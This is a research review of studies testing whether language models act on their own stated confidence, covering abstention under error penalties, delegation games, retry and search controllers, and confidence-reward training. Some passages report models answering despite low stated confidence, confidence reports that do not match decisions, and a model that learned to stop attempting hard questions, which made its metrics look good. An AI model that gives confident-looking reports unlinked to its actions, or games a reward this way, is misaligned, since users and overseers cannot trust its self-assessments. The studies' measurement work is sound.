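Users rarely tell a model how confident it has to be. They are more likely to know how much a mistake would cost, and the model then has to work out the threshold. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model's confidence in its answer is c, then

expected score from answering = c − λ(1 − c)

This is zero or more when c(1 + λ) is at least λ, so the model should answer only if

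c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.2 on average, so the model should withhold it. An answer with a 95% chance scores 0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.45. With λ = 100, the threshold is about 99%.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test called RiskEval around this rule. They stated the penalty in the prompt and varied it from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from GSM8K, the GPQA Diamond science problems and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions. The models, which included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose, even on HLE. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so a rise in confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering.

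GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence on HLE was 67%, below the 91% required to answer at a penalty of 10. At penalties of 10 and above, only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence. When Wang and colleagues withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold, GPT-5-mini's normalized utility (its average score, rescaled to make different penalties comparable) rose from −0.537 to −0.087.

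The improvement shows how much GPT-5-mini lost by answering too often. It doesn't show that the model's confidence was a good guide to which answers to withhold, since withholding all of them would have scored zero, better than −0.087. All ten models for which Wang and colleagues report HLE results still scored below zero under the rule because they were overconfident.

RiskEval's firmest result is therefore that the models answered even when their stated confidence was too low to justify answering. This inconsistency doesn't depend on whether the confidence was calibrated. Instructing the models to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions may fit some internal probability better than they fit the confidence it writes.

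### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The second phase of the four-phase study tested which answers a model withholds, while RiskEval tested whether a model withholds more answers as the penalty for a mistake rises. A model can withhold its least confident answers without withholding more of them when the penalty is higher. Of the four phases, only the fourth, which used stated thresholds, tested something close to RiskEval's question.

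The four-phase study's results describe only models that will abstain when a prompt urges caution, and not every model does. The researchers needed models that abstained often enough to analyse, so they left out Llama 3.1 70B, which had abstained on only 4% of questions. They would have had to leave out many of RiskEval's models for the same reason.

Whether a model abstains can depend on the prompt's wording. The fourth-phase prompt that worked for GPT-4o had no clear effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, Gemma's abstention varied with both its confidence and the threshold.

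*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of wording from the effect of the threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of small open models (three to eight billion parameters). The prompt stated the threshold and a matching scoring rule. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and abstaining 0.75. Half of the prompts also instructed the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

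At a threshold of 75%, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase reduced abstention by 5.5 points. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which would not happen if they consistently compared a fixed confidence with the threshold. In one model, this happened on 40% of the questions.

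These models abstained so often with the added line that there was little room for an increase. But other models Moon tested abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and the higher threshold raised their abstention rate by at most 3.4 percentage points. A model can therefore abstain often because of the wording alone, regardless of its confidence or the stakes.

RiskEval's models had to convert a penalty into a threshold, and they may have failed at that step. Moon's experiment shows that stating the threshold directly isn't enough, at least for small models. In a further test, the prompt gave the model its own answer, the probability that the answer was right and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4,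 scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold hardly changed how often they abstained.

Larger models seem to respond more to stated stakes. Moon describes earlier tests in which frontier models abstained more as the stated penalty or threshold rose, though less than they should have. Question format may help explain RiskEval's low abstention rates. In the four-phase study, abstaining was one more numbered option on a list, while a model that works through an HLE problem has to discard an answer it has already reached. Difficulty can't explain the low rates, since harder questions should lead to more abstention.

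### Newer models and longer reasoning

Results from more recent models suggest that longer reasoning can make a model answer too readily. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions in *UtilityBench*. Half of the questions had answers. The others had false premises or lacked necessary information, so the model should have refused, asked for clarification or corrected the premise. The table gives results for four models with their reasoning modes turned off.

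| Model | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions refused | All questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 62% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% | 82% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% | 92% | 43% |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered more questions correctly than GPT-5 but was worse at refusing the ones it should have refused. Turning on reasoning had the same mixed effect in all four models that Lei and colleagues tried it on. At its highest reasoning setting, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 77% of answerable questions correctly, up from 61%, but refused 63% of unanswerable ones, down from 79%.

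This is only indirect evidence about self-monitoring, because anyone who reads a question carefully can often see that its premise is false.

Lei and colleagues also compared the decision to answer with stated confidence in five models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus. They ranked each model's responses by each measure, replaced those below a cutoff with refusals, and averaged the resulting scores over every possible cutoff. On a scale from 0 to 100, stated confidence scored 5.6 to 6.5 points higher than the decision. Some advantage is unsurprising, since a graded rating, unlike a yes-or-no decision, can rank the answered questions. But the advantage fell to between 2.9 and 4.3 points when the prompt included a hint about refusing. With the hint, the models' decisions apparently reflected more of the doubt already present in their ratings.

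### Confidence as a readiness to commit

Kumaran's follow-up suggested that even when abstention follows stated confidence, the rating may reflect a model's readiness to commit to an answer more than its estimate of whether the answer is correct. In that study, models first answered a question and rated their confidence. They later saw their answer again, without the rating, and either abstained or committed to showing it to a fictitious user.

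The decision-truth gap is the AUROC of confidence for predicting whether a model answers or abstains, minus its AUROC for predicting correctness on the same questions. A positive gap means that confidence predicts the decision better than it predicts correctness. For stated confidence, the gap averaged +0.16 across eight model configurations, four of them reasoning models, and several datasets, prompts and rating scales. The average was close to zero for confidence calculated from the probabilities of the answer options.

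A positive gap can arise even if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gives every answer it rates at 70% or higher and abstains on the rest. Its ratings then predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if they are poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran therefore examined what stated confidence contains beyond the evidence for the answer. In the models without reasoning, the option probabilities were the best available measure of that evidence, so Kumaran subtracted from each confidence rating the part they predicted. If answers with a certain probability usually get a rating of 80% and one gets 90%, its remainder is +10 points. These remainders predicted whether the model later answered or abstained (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness only at about chance (0.49). When Kumaran instead subtracted from the option probabilities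 the part that the ratings predicted, the remainders predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer. But a mistake that affects both the rating and the decision to commit could produce much the same result. For example, a model might overestimate its chance of being right because its wrong answer contains a name that is common in its training data. This would raise its rating and make it more likely to commit. Remainders made up of such mistakes would predict commitment but not correctness, even if the rating were only an estimate of correctness. Kumaran's analysis assumes that errors in the estimate would predict neither commitment nor correctness, which holds only if those errors don't also affect the decision. In several cases, though, answers with higher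 remainders were less often right, which favours Kumaran's reading because random errors in the estimate would not cause that.

In Gemma 4 31B, most of the signal that predicts whether the model will commit to an answer or abstain develops after it has answered, so its readiness to commit may come from evaluating that answer. Its activations at the end of the question predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68. Activations immediately after the answer predicted it with an AUROC of 0.94, although the model had not yet learned that it could abstain. Those same activations predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran and colleagues had earlier found that Gemma 3 stores the evaluation behind its stated confidence at a position just after the answer.

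Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along the direction that separated its high confidence ratings from its low ones, after removing the part shared with the option probabilities. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention, but steering towards high confidence reduced it only slightly, perhaps because the model abstained on just 15% of questions without steering. This is better evidence than the steering in the four-phase study, because the direction came from ratings that Gemma gave before the prompts mentioned abstaining. However, the result comes from one model and 200 test questions.

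Stated confidence and abstention can be correlated for at least three reasons. The model might use its stated confidence to decide whether to answer. An internal state might produce both the stated confidence and the decision. Or a feature of the question, such as an obscure name, might separately lead to low confidence and an abstention. Kumaran's models decided without access to their ratings, so the ratings can't have caused the decisions, and the steering result suggests that a shared internal state produced both. This can still amount to monitoring and control, because information about the answer guides what the model does. But a reward could then make stated confidence more accurate without changing the decision, if training altered only how the model turns its internal state into a number.

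### Tests that don't ask for a rating

If stated confidence is only a by-product, researchers can leave it out and look for self-monitoring in behaviour alone, as they do with animals. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models with a "Delegate Game". Each model was first given a teammate's record on similar questions. It then either answered each new question itself or passed it to the teammate. The goal was for the pair to get as many right as possible. A model that can detect which questions it can answer correctly should answer those and delegate the rest.

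Ackerman knew from an earlier test which questions each model got right. To rule out cues that anyone could see, the analysis controlled for topic, question length, answer type or a human rating of difficulty. For some models, it also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, but the relationship was weak, with a highest partial correlation of 0.3 (1 is perfect). Delegation was more closely related to a model's uncertainty than to its errors. When Ackerman measured uncertainty by how widely the model's probability was spread over the options, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

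The models often relied on misleading cues as well. Almost 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Most other teams did substantially worse than their better member would have done alone. OpenAI's models nearly always delegated too few questions, which suggests that training had made them tend to answer even when they were uncertain.

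In the standard game, a model might delegate just because no answer is strong enough to compete with that option, without assessing its answer, as in the four-phase study. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model only chose whether to answer or delegate and never gave an answer. Models could still succeed, so the effect doesn't require particular answers to compete with the option to delegate.

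A second game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. Ackerman showed a model a question from the earlier test, told it that its previous answer had been wrong, without revealing that answer, and asked for a different one. The model had to work out what it would normally say and avoid saying it. Because models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, Ackerman also ran a neutral version for comparison, telling the model that its earlier answer had been lost in transmission. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose changes on both sets of questions could not be explained by guessing, choosing implausible answers or becoming more random. The pattern of success across models differed from that in the Delegate Game, so anticipating an answer may be a separate ability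 from judging whether it is right.

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery tests the decisions a model makes before answering and its choice afterwards to keep or withdraw the answer. The later choice is scored as the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, so a model that keeps or withdraws everything scores zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 39 percentage points, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 32 and GPT-5.4 scored 28. These models must have had some information about which answers were wrong, though it could have come from visible features of the questions. Other models were no more likely to withdraw wrong answers than right ones. On six questions designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models got every one wrong, kept every answer and bet that each was right.

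A separate task tested control before answering. The model could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 98.6% of the questions directly. Cacioli describes them as monitoring without regulating, because they could tell some of their wrong answers from right ones afterwards but almost never asked for help beforehand. Gemma 3 27B showed roughly the reverse. It answered only 36% directly, but it withdrew wrong answers at a rate just 11 points higher than right ones. Haiku 4.5 fell between these models, answering 85% directly and asking for hints on 14%.

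The scoring makes Sonnet's behaviour look more sensible than that description suggests. A hint earns at most half credit, so it is worth requesting only when the model's chance of being right without it is below one half. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit by answering nearly everything directly, so hints could have improved its expected score on only a few questions. Haiku asked for more hints and earned 80%. GPT-5.4 earned 84%, so it had more to gain from hints than Sonnet, but choosing perfectly when to ask would have added only about 8 points. Across the 20 models, Cacioli found little correlation (0.17) between sensitivity after answering and the rate of direct answers, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.57. A better test would vary the credit available after a hint. If Sonnet still never asked when it could earn almost full credit after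 a hint, its doubts would clearly not be guiding that choice.

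## Whether doubt leads a model to check, retry or search

A model that has low confidence in its answer can withhold it, work longer, start again or look something up. Low confidence alone doesn't justify the extra effort. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. Another attempt may be worthwhile if it would raise that chance to 50%, but not if the model lacks a fact that it can't work out by reasoning. People also take into account whether more effort would help when they search their memory. If doubt guides effort, effort should vary with confidence, but the least confident answers need not get the most.

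### Confidence and the length of reasoning

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues looked for a link between a model's doubt and what it does next. They gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, 100 problems involving text, code and images. Before solving each problem, the model was told to rate from 0 to 1, without calculating anything, how strongly it felt that it knew the answer. After solving it, the model rated its confidence in the answer. In most models, both ratings predicted success. The AUROC of the second rating was 0.87 for GPT-OSS and 0.66 for Gemma 4, the lowest.

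Cao and colleagues then compared the length of each model's reasoning on the 30% of problems where it was least confident and the 30% where it was most confident. Anthropic's models usually reasoned for longer when they were less confident, but no model did so consistently, and several open models did the reverse.

This is weaker evidence against control than it seems. Hard problems take more steps whether or not a model doubts itself, so even the pattern in Anthropic's models doesn't show that doubt lengthened their reasoning. A model that reasons briefly about a problem it can't solve may also be giving up sensibly. A better test would use activation steering to lower a model's confidence on the same problem, then measure whether it reasons for longer.

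### A controller that acts on the ratings

Cao and colleagues also built a program that uses the ratings to decide when a model should try again. It works in five steps:

1. The model gives its first rating, before any reasoning.
2. It solves the problem, rates its answer and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A small classifier uses the two ratings to estimate whether the answer is right. The researchers fitted it to the same model's ratings and results on the 100 earlier problems. If the estimate is high enough, the program accepts the answer.
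4. Otherwise, the program tells the model to try a different method. The model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it back to the same mistake. It gets up to four attempts.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate judge picks one. It sees the reasoning and answers in random order, without the ratings.

The table compares this controller with other ways of spending more computation on 1,859 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the problems in every case.

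| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Prompt to keep reasoning | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Critique and revise | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, then combine | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Controller | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

Sonnet itself did not change, so its ratings already contained information useful for deciding when to retry. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model did the monitoring, while the program handled control. The program also had to learn what chance of success each rating indicated, because this can differ between models.

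The ratings' contribution to the improvement is less clear. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where Sonnet had rated its first answer low, and fell from 67% to 64% on those where it had rated its first answer high. But the controller made few further attempts at the problems with high ratings, and those with low ratings had far more room for improvement.

Cao and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on 100 of the problems, giving the same number of retries to problems chosen at random. The controller got 47.0% right, random retries got 45.7% and a single attempt got 44.0%. The confidence interval for the controller ran from 37% to 57%, so this test can't show that the ratings improved the final accuracy. The ratings did help the controller decide when to stop. The first answers it accepted were right 77% of the time, against 43% when the program stopped at random. The extra attempts,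 the feedback between them and the judge may account for much of the overall gain.

The ratings did not help in choosing among attempts at the same problem. Picking the highest-rated of four attempts gave 44.0% accuracy, the same as making one attempt. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.270 across problems, but typically only 0.048 across attempts at the same problem. This suggests that Sonnet's confidence mostly reflected the problem and only slightly how a particular attempt had gone, much as Hathidara found with agents. However, Sonnet saw its earlier ratings whenever it tried again, which may have kept its later ratings close to them.

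### Checks that leave the answer alone

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with phrases like "wait" or "let me check that". A model can learn to write these phrases out of habit, just as it can learn to hedge, even though they look like monitoring. They are evidence of control only if the checks sometimes change what the model does next.

Many checks just confirm what the model has already written. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used a second model to find such steps in solutions to mathematics problems, including checks that came after a right answer. A good check should confirm a right answer, so cases where the first answer was wrong are more informative. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined these cases in DeepSeek-R1, which often kept checking its work after giving an answer. The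 checks mostly repeated the earlier reasoning and corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format.

Models also don't seem to check most on the problems they are most likely to get wrong. Across eight models, *First Try Matters* (2025) found more checking after the first answer on the fairly easy problems of MATH-500 than on the much harder problems of the AIME mathematics competition. If doubt prompted the checks, we would expect the opposite. But on hard problems the models reached a first answer later, and they may have noticed and abandoned failing approaches along the way. Studies of what follows the first answer show that these later checks rarely help, but they don't measure how much models correct themselves before it.

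### A marker for doubt during reasoning

A model could report its doubt as soon as it arises, while there is still time to do something about it. Alongside their work on stated confidence, Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a special marker whenever it was unsure of a fact during its reasoning. They used reinforcement learning with four levels of reward:

| Final answer | No marker | Marker |
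|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

A response with more than two markers lost half a point for each extra one, up to two points.

These numbers set a threshold for doubt. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model's average reward is 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 without a marker and 3.5p with one. The marker gives a higher average reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%, so the reward encourages a yes-or-no version of stated confidence. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, so the model has no reason to fail on purpose.

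Guo and colleagues connected the marker to a system that looks up evidence, and tested it on 1,100 new questions. With the untrained model, which had the same instructions about the marker, the system looked up evidence for 128 of 848 wrong answers (15.1%). With the trained model, it did so for 576 of 653 (88.2%), and about 83% of all the answers it checked were wrong.

The final decision to retrieve comes from a separate probe that reads the model's activations around the marker. The marker appeared in only about 76% of the trained model's wrong answers, so it can't account for the whole 88.2%, and the full system must have caught some errors that the model did not mark. In a related test, the marker appeared with 73% of wrong answers and 41% of right ones, which is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.66 for a yes-or-no signal.

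Writing the marker may change the model's own reasoning as well as alert another system, since the training also changed the model's predictions for the words before and after the marker. In one example, the model was asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born. It correctly named Alice Paul, failed to recall her birthplace, wrote the marker and then gave the marker as its answer, which amounts to abstaining.

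In another example, the doubt had no effect. Asked for the home country of a film's composer, the model stated that he was Indian, wrote the marker, added that it was not sure, and answered "Indian" anyway. The correct answer was Singapore. The reward gives the model no reason to do otherwise, since a marked wrong answer and a marked refusal both earn zero, and a guess might be right.

Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5% across six sets of factual questions because the model learned to finish its responses, and there is no sign that it reasoned better. The untrained model completed its answer line in only 59% of responses, while the trained model did so in nearly all of them. Among responses with an answer line, about 30% were right before training and 29% after. So far, the marker looks mainly like an alert. Researchers could test this directly by deleting the marker as soon as the model writes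 it, or inserting one where the model wrote none, and seeing whether the answer changes.

As a signal to search, the marker worked about as well as stated confidence. On five datasets, with one search allowed per question, the marker-trained model got 40.9% right and searched on 61% of questions. The model trained to state its confidence got 41.6% right and searched on 48%. A baseline that always searched got 28.4%. Neither trained model was tested with a search on every question, so these results can't show how much the models gained from choosing well when to search.

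### When models search for themselves

Many commercial models can decide whether to search the web. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested this with 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training had ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on just 39 of 191 news questions, although it got 38 of those 39 right. On 90 of the 152 where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information", so it apparently had some sign that it lacked the answer but abstained instead of searching. The prompt told Mistral Small to search only for current or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a difference in the code.

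A model can make good decisions about when to search without monitoring itself, because the wording of a question can show that it is about the news. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, more than half of the news questions contained a year or a word like "recent", but only one of the general-knowledge questions did. Each model's score was the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it failed to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on questions with a time cue and 0.58 on those without one. Even the questions without a cue often asked about details so specific that a reader could tell they came from the news.

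Changing the cost of a search gives a stricter test, because the cost can change while the question stays the same. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 factual questions with one optional search each. If the model searched, the reward for a right answer was multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65, which the prompt stated. The model should therefore search when

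factor × chance of being right after searching > chance of being right from memory

The model was right 58% of the time when it searched on every question. Multiplying that by a factor of 0.6 makes a search worth about 0.35, so a model with a 25% chance of being right from memory should search. A factor of 0.2 reduces the value of a search to about 0.12, so the same model should answer directly.

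Qwen searched on 98% of the questions with reasoning turned off and on 61% with it turned on. With reasoning on, it adjusted only weakly to the cost of searching. It tended to answer if it produced a plausible candidate and search otherwise. Like the cues that Koriat described in people, this rule may draw on the model's own state, but it doesn't account for the cost of searching.

Ding and colleagues then asked Qwen for its confidence separately, corrected the number using its past results, and put the corrected number in the prompt. The correction reduced the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. Qwen now varied its searching much more with the penalty for searching, and its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. Always searching gave 0.213 and never searching gave 0.226. As with the retry controller, the information came from the model, but an outside program had to extract it and convert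 it into a usable probability. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the correction from the benefit of having any number in the prompt.

Qwen can weigh search costs when it is given the probabilities. In a simple game, it looked for a prize in one of three boxes and could pay to check a box before choosing. It followed the best strategy in 94% of games when the prompt gave the probability that each box held the prize, and in 23% when the prompt didn't. The low score is unsurprising, since the model had no other way to know the probabilities. The high score suggests that Qwen's weak response to search costs doesn't come from an inability to reason about them.

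Penalizing checks during training wasn't enough to produce this flexibility. In a programming task, Qwen had to read data files whose format it could partly guess from their names. It could test its guess first or just run the code, and both reduced the final reward. After reinforcement learning, it still tested first every time, regardless of how the two penalties compared. It varied its approach when the prompt included probabilities from a small model that predicted formats from file names. The uncertainty was about the file, so this task concerns control more than self-monitoring.

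*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models can also ask for too much help. A model's answer about whether it needs help is not a reliable guide to what it does. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared models' yes-or-no answers about whether they needed a tool with their tool use, and found that the two could differ. One model's answers implied that it never needed a tool, but its test results showed that it sometimes did.

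A probe of the model's activations may again be a better signal than its stated confidence. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used outside controllers to decide when Qwen3-4B should use a tool. In one comparison, a controller based on a probe achieved higher accuracy with fewer tool calls than one based on stated confidence. So many of the stated confidence values were tied that three of the five cutoffs tested gave identical results.

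### What tools do to confidence

Searching can also change a model's confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Qwen 2.5 (3B): one without tools, one prompted to use them, and one trained by reinforcement learning to use them. The table shows average stated confidence on questions all three got wrong, so lower is better.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
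|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Python | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running Python code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can look like support for a wrong answer. The model may also treat searching itself as a reason for confidence.

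This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The search questions were factual and the Python questions mathematical, so the type of question changed along with the tool. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 also fell from 63% to 49% when it only had a prompt for using Python, so its lower confidence may partly reflect trouble writing code. Giving one agent search results of varying relevance, or hiding some error messages, would test the proposed cause more directly.

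Stated confidence can also be a poor guide to the outcome of a long task. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed agents based on four models for up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict the outcome better than the step number alone. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

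Agents' activations seem to predict success better than their output probabilities do. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained probes to predict whether three coding models would succeed in three programming environments. In all nine combinations, the best method using activations had a higher AUROC than the best one using only output probabilities, by 0.03 to 0.14. The comparison did not include stated confidence. The agents never saw the probes' predictions, so here too they could not use the monitor's output.

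Xuan and colleagues tried to correct overconfidence in search agents with a confidence reward. On Natural Questions, plain RLCR made the 3B model's confidence far more accurate, but the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 43% to 22%. Its AUROC of 0.94 is misleading, because a model that stops trying on hard questions gives wrong answers that are easy to recognize. The drop fits with RLCR giving models only a weak incentive to attempt hard questions.

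Their alternative guarantees that any right answer earns at least 1 and any wrong one at most 0. If its two calibration terms have equal weight, it is the same as RLCR with one more point for a right answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, then earns 0.11 on average, up from 0.01 under RLCR. Trained this way, the 3B model was 45.5% accurate on Natural Questions. Its AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.60 after training without a confidence reward, and its calibration error was 0.30, down from 0.53. On all three search datasets, its calibration error was almost equal to its Brier score, which would happen if the model nearly always stated 0% or 100% confidence. It may therefore have learned something closer to a yes-or-no judgement than a graded one.

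The same reward reduced calibration error for the Python agent, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024. For both kinds of agent, the reward depended on the final answer, the stated confidence and the format of the response. An agent that searched on every question would earn as much as one that searched only when unsure, if both gave the same answers with the same confidence.

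## Training the report compared with training the decision

Under RLCR, nothing a model does after stating its confidence affects its reward. But if training strengthens a signal that also guides abstention, a model that learns to state its confidence accurately should also get better at choosing which answers to withhold. If training changes only how the model turns that signal into a number, those choices should stay the same.

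The direct test is to train only the report and then measure a decision that was never rewarded. A researcher would train a model with RLCR, give it new questions with the option to abstain and a stated penalty for errors, and compare its choices with those it made before training. The experiment would also need a control model trained to state low confidence for every answer, because a model that states lower confidence might abstain more often on all questions.

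No published study appears to have run this test on a model trained with a confidence reward. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark for self-knowledge in language models, notes that earlier work on calibration did not test whether calibration carries over to choosing actions. Researchers use an external rule to turn RLCR's confidence scores into abstentions. The nearest evidence comes from models that learned to state confidence by imitation.

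### One model trained both ways

Besides testing stated thresholds, Moon trained two versions of Qwen 2.5 (7B) using the same estimates of how likely its answers to trivia questions were to be right. To get them, Moon asked Qwen whether each answer was true and corrected the probability it gave to "True" using its past results. One version learned to state the estimate as its confidence after answering. The other learned to answer when the estimate was above a threshold in the prompt (50% or 90% during training) and otherwise to say "I don't know".

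Moon then tested both versions on 500 new questions with a threshold of 75%, where a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −3 and an abstention 0.

| Model | What decides whether to answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | The model | −0.054 |
| Original Qwen | Outside rule using stated confidence | −0.710 |
| Trained to state confidence | The model | −0.128 |
| Trained to state confidence | Outside rule using stated confidence | +0.074 |
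| Trained to answer or abstain | The model | +0.088 |

Training the report made Qwen's stated confidence useful to an outside rule, but Qwen's own decisions did not improve. When Moon trained the decision with the same estimates, Qwen decided about as well as the rule. These results are what we would expect if confidence training changes only the stated confidence. But each kind of training had only one run, and the scores are close enough that the apparent decline from −0.054 to −0.128 may be noise.

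OLMo 3 (7B) behaved differently. Its confidence training failed, but its decisions still changed. In two of three runs, the trained model stated 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. At the 75% threshold, its abstention rate on 1,000 questions rose from 70% before confidence training to 92% after, and its average score rose from −0.234 to −0.021, though Moon gives these figures for only one run.

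Training the report can therefore affect an unrewarded decision, but here the effect looks largely like hedging that spread from the stated confidence to the decision whether to answer. OLMo abstained about as often (93%) when the threshold was only 60%. It was somewhat selective about which questions it answered, since Moon's figures imply that its wrong answers fell from 133 to 25 and its right ones from 165 to 54, but it would have scored slightly better at the 75% threshold by always abstaining.

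### Other behaviour that nobody rewarded directly

*LACIE* (2024), by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, trained models to convey their confidence to a second model that served as the listener. The training favoured responses that led the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The trained models abstained more often than models trained with any of the comparison methods. The training may have rewarded abstention indirectly, because admitting ignorance helps keep a listener from accepting a wrong answer. Training the models only to be truthful, without a listener, also made them abstain more than the base models did.

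*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) found that, after supervised training on confidence alone, models wrote longer solutions and checked their work more often when their confidence was low, although the training had not taught them to check. Harder problems could explain both the low confidence and the longer solutions, as in the models that Cao and colleagues tested.

RLCR may have done little more than preserve Qwen 3 (4B)'s existing tendency to decline hard questions. The model declined about as many of the hard questions in modified HotpotQA after RLCR training as before it, but far fewer after training for correctness.

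Kumaran's steering of Gemma 4 changed whether the model abstained by acting through part of the signal behind stated confidence. This gives some reason to expect that rewarding stated confidence would also affect decisions. But Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the reward may mainly affect the final step of writing the confidence number.

### The same score, with someone else applying the threshold

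In theory, rewarding stated confidence is almost the same as rewarding good decisions. Wu and colleagues showed that the RLCR reward equals an answer's average score over all thresholds if an outside rule withholds the answer whenever its stated confidence is below the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result, apart from a factor of two, with a simpler score that it also uses to compare methods. That score is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for a withheld one, where t is the user's threshold.

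The average can also give some thresholds more weight than others. Tan and colleagues prove that if the weighting is continuous and never negative, and the average stays finite, a deliberately wrong answer never earns a higher reward than an honest one. A developer who expects very cautious users could therefore give more weight to high thresholds.

Training the report is equivalent to training the decision only if something applies the threshold to the reported confidence. Suppose a model trained with RLCR states 40% confidence, and the user wants only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. A rule that compares the two numbers will withhold the answer. If the user instead prompts the model to decide whether to answer, it may answer anyway, because its training never rewarded it for making that comparison.

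Wu and colleagues used such a rule to test their confidence-trained model, a version of Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics problems. On 100 very hard problems, its AUROC was 0.90, against 0.79 for a version trained only for correctness. At a 50% threshold, the rule showed a right answer or withheld a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the correctness-trained version and 72% for GPT-5. Withholding every answer would have scored about 60%, since the model solved 39.5% of the problems.

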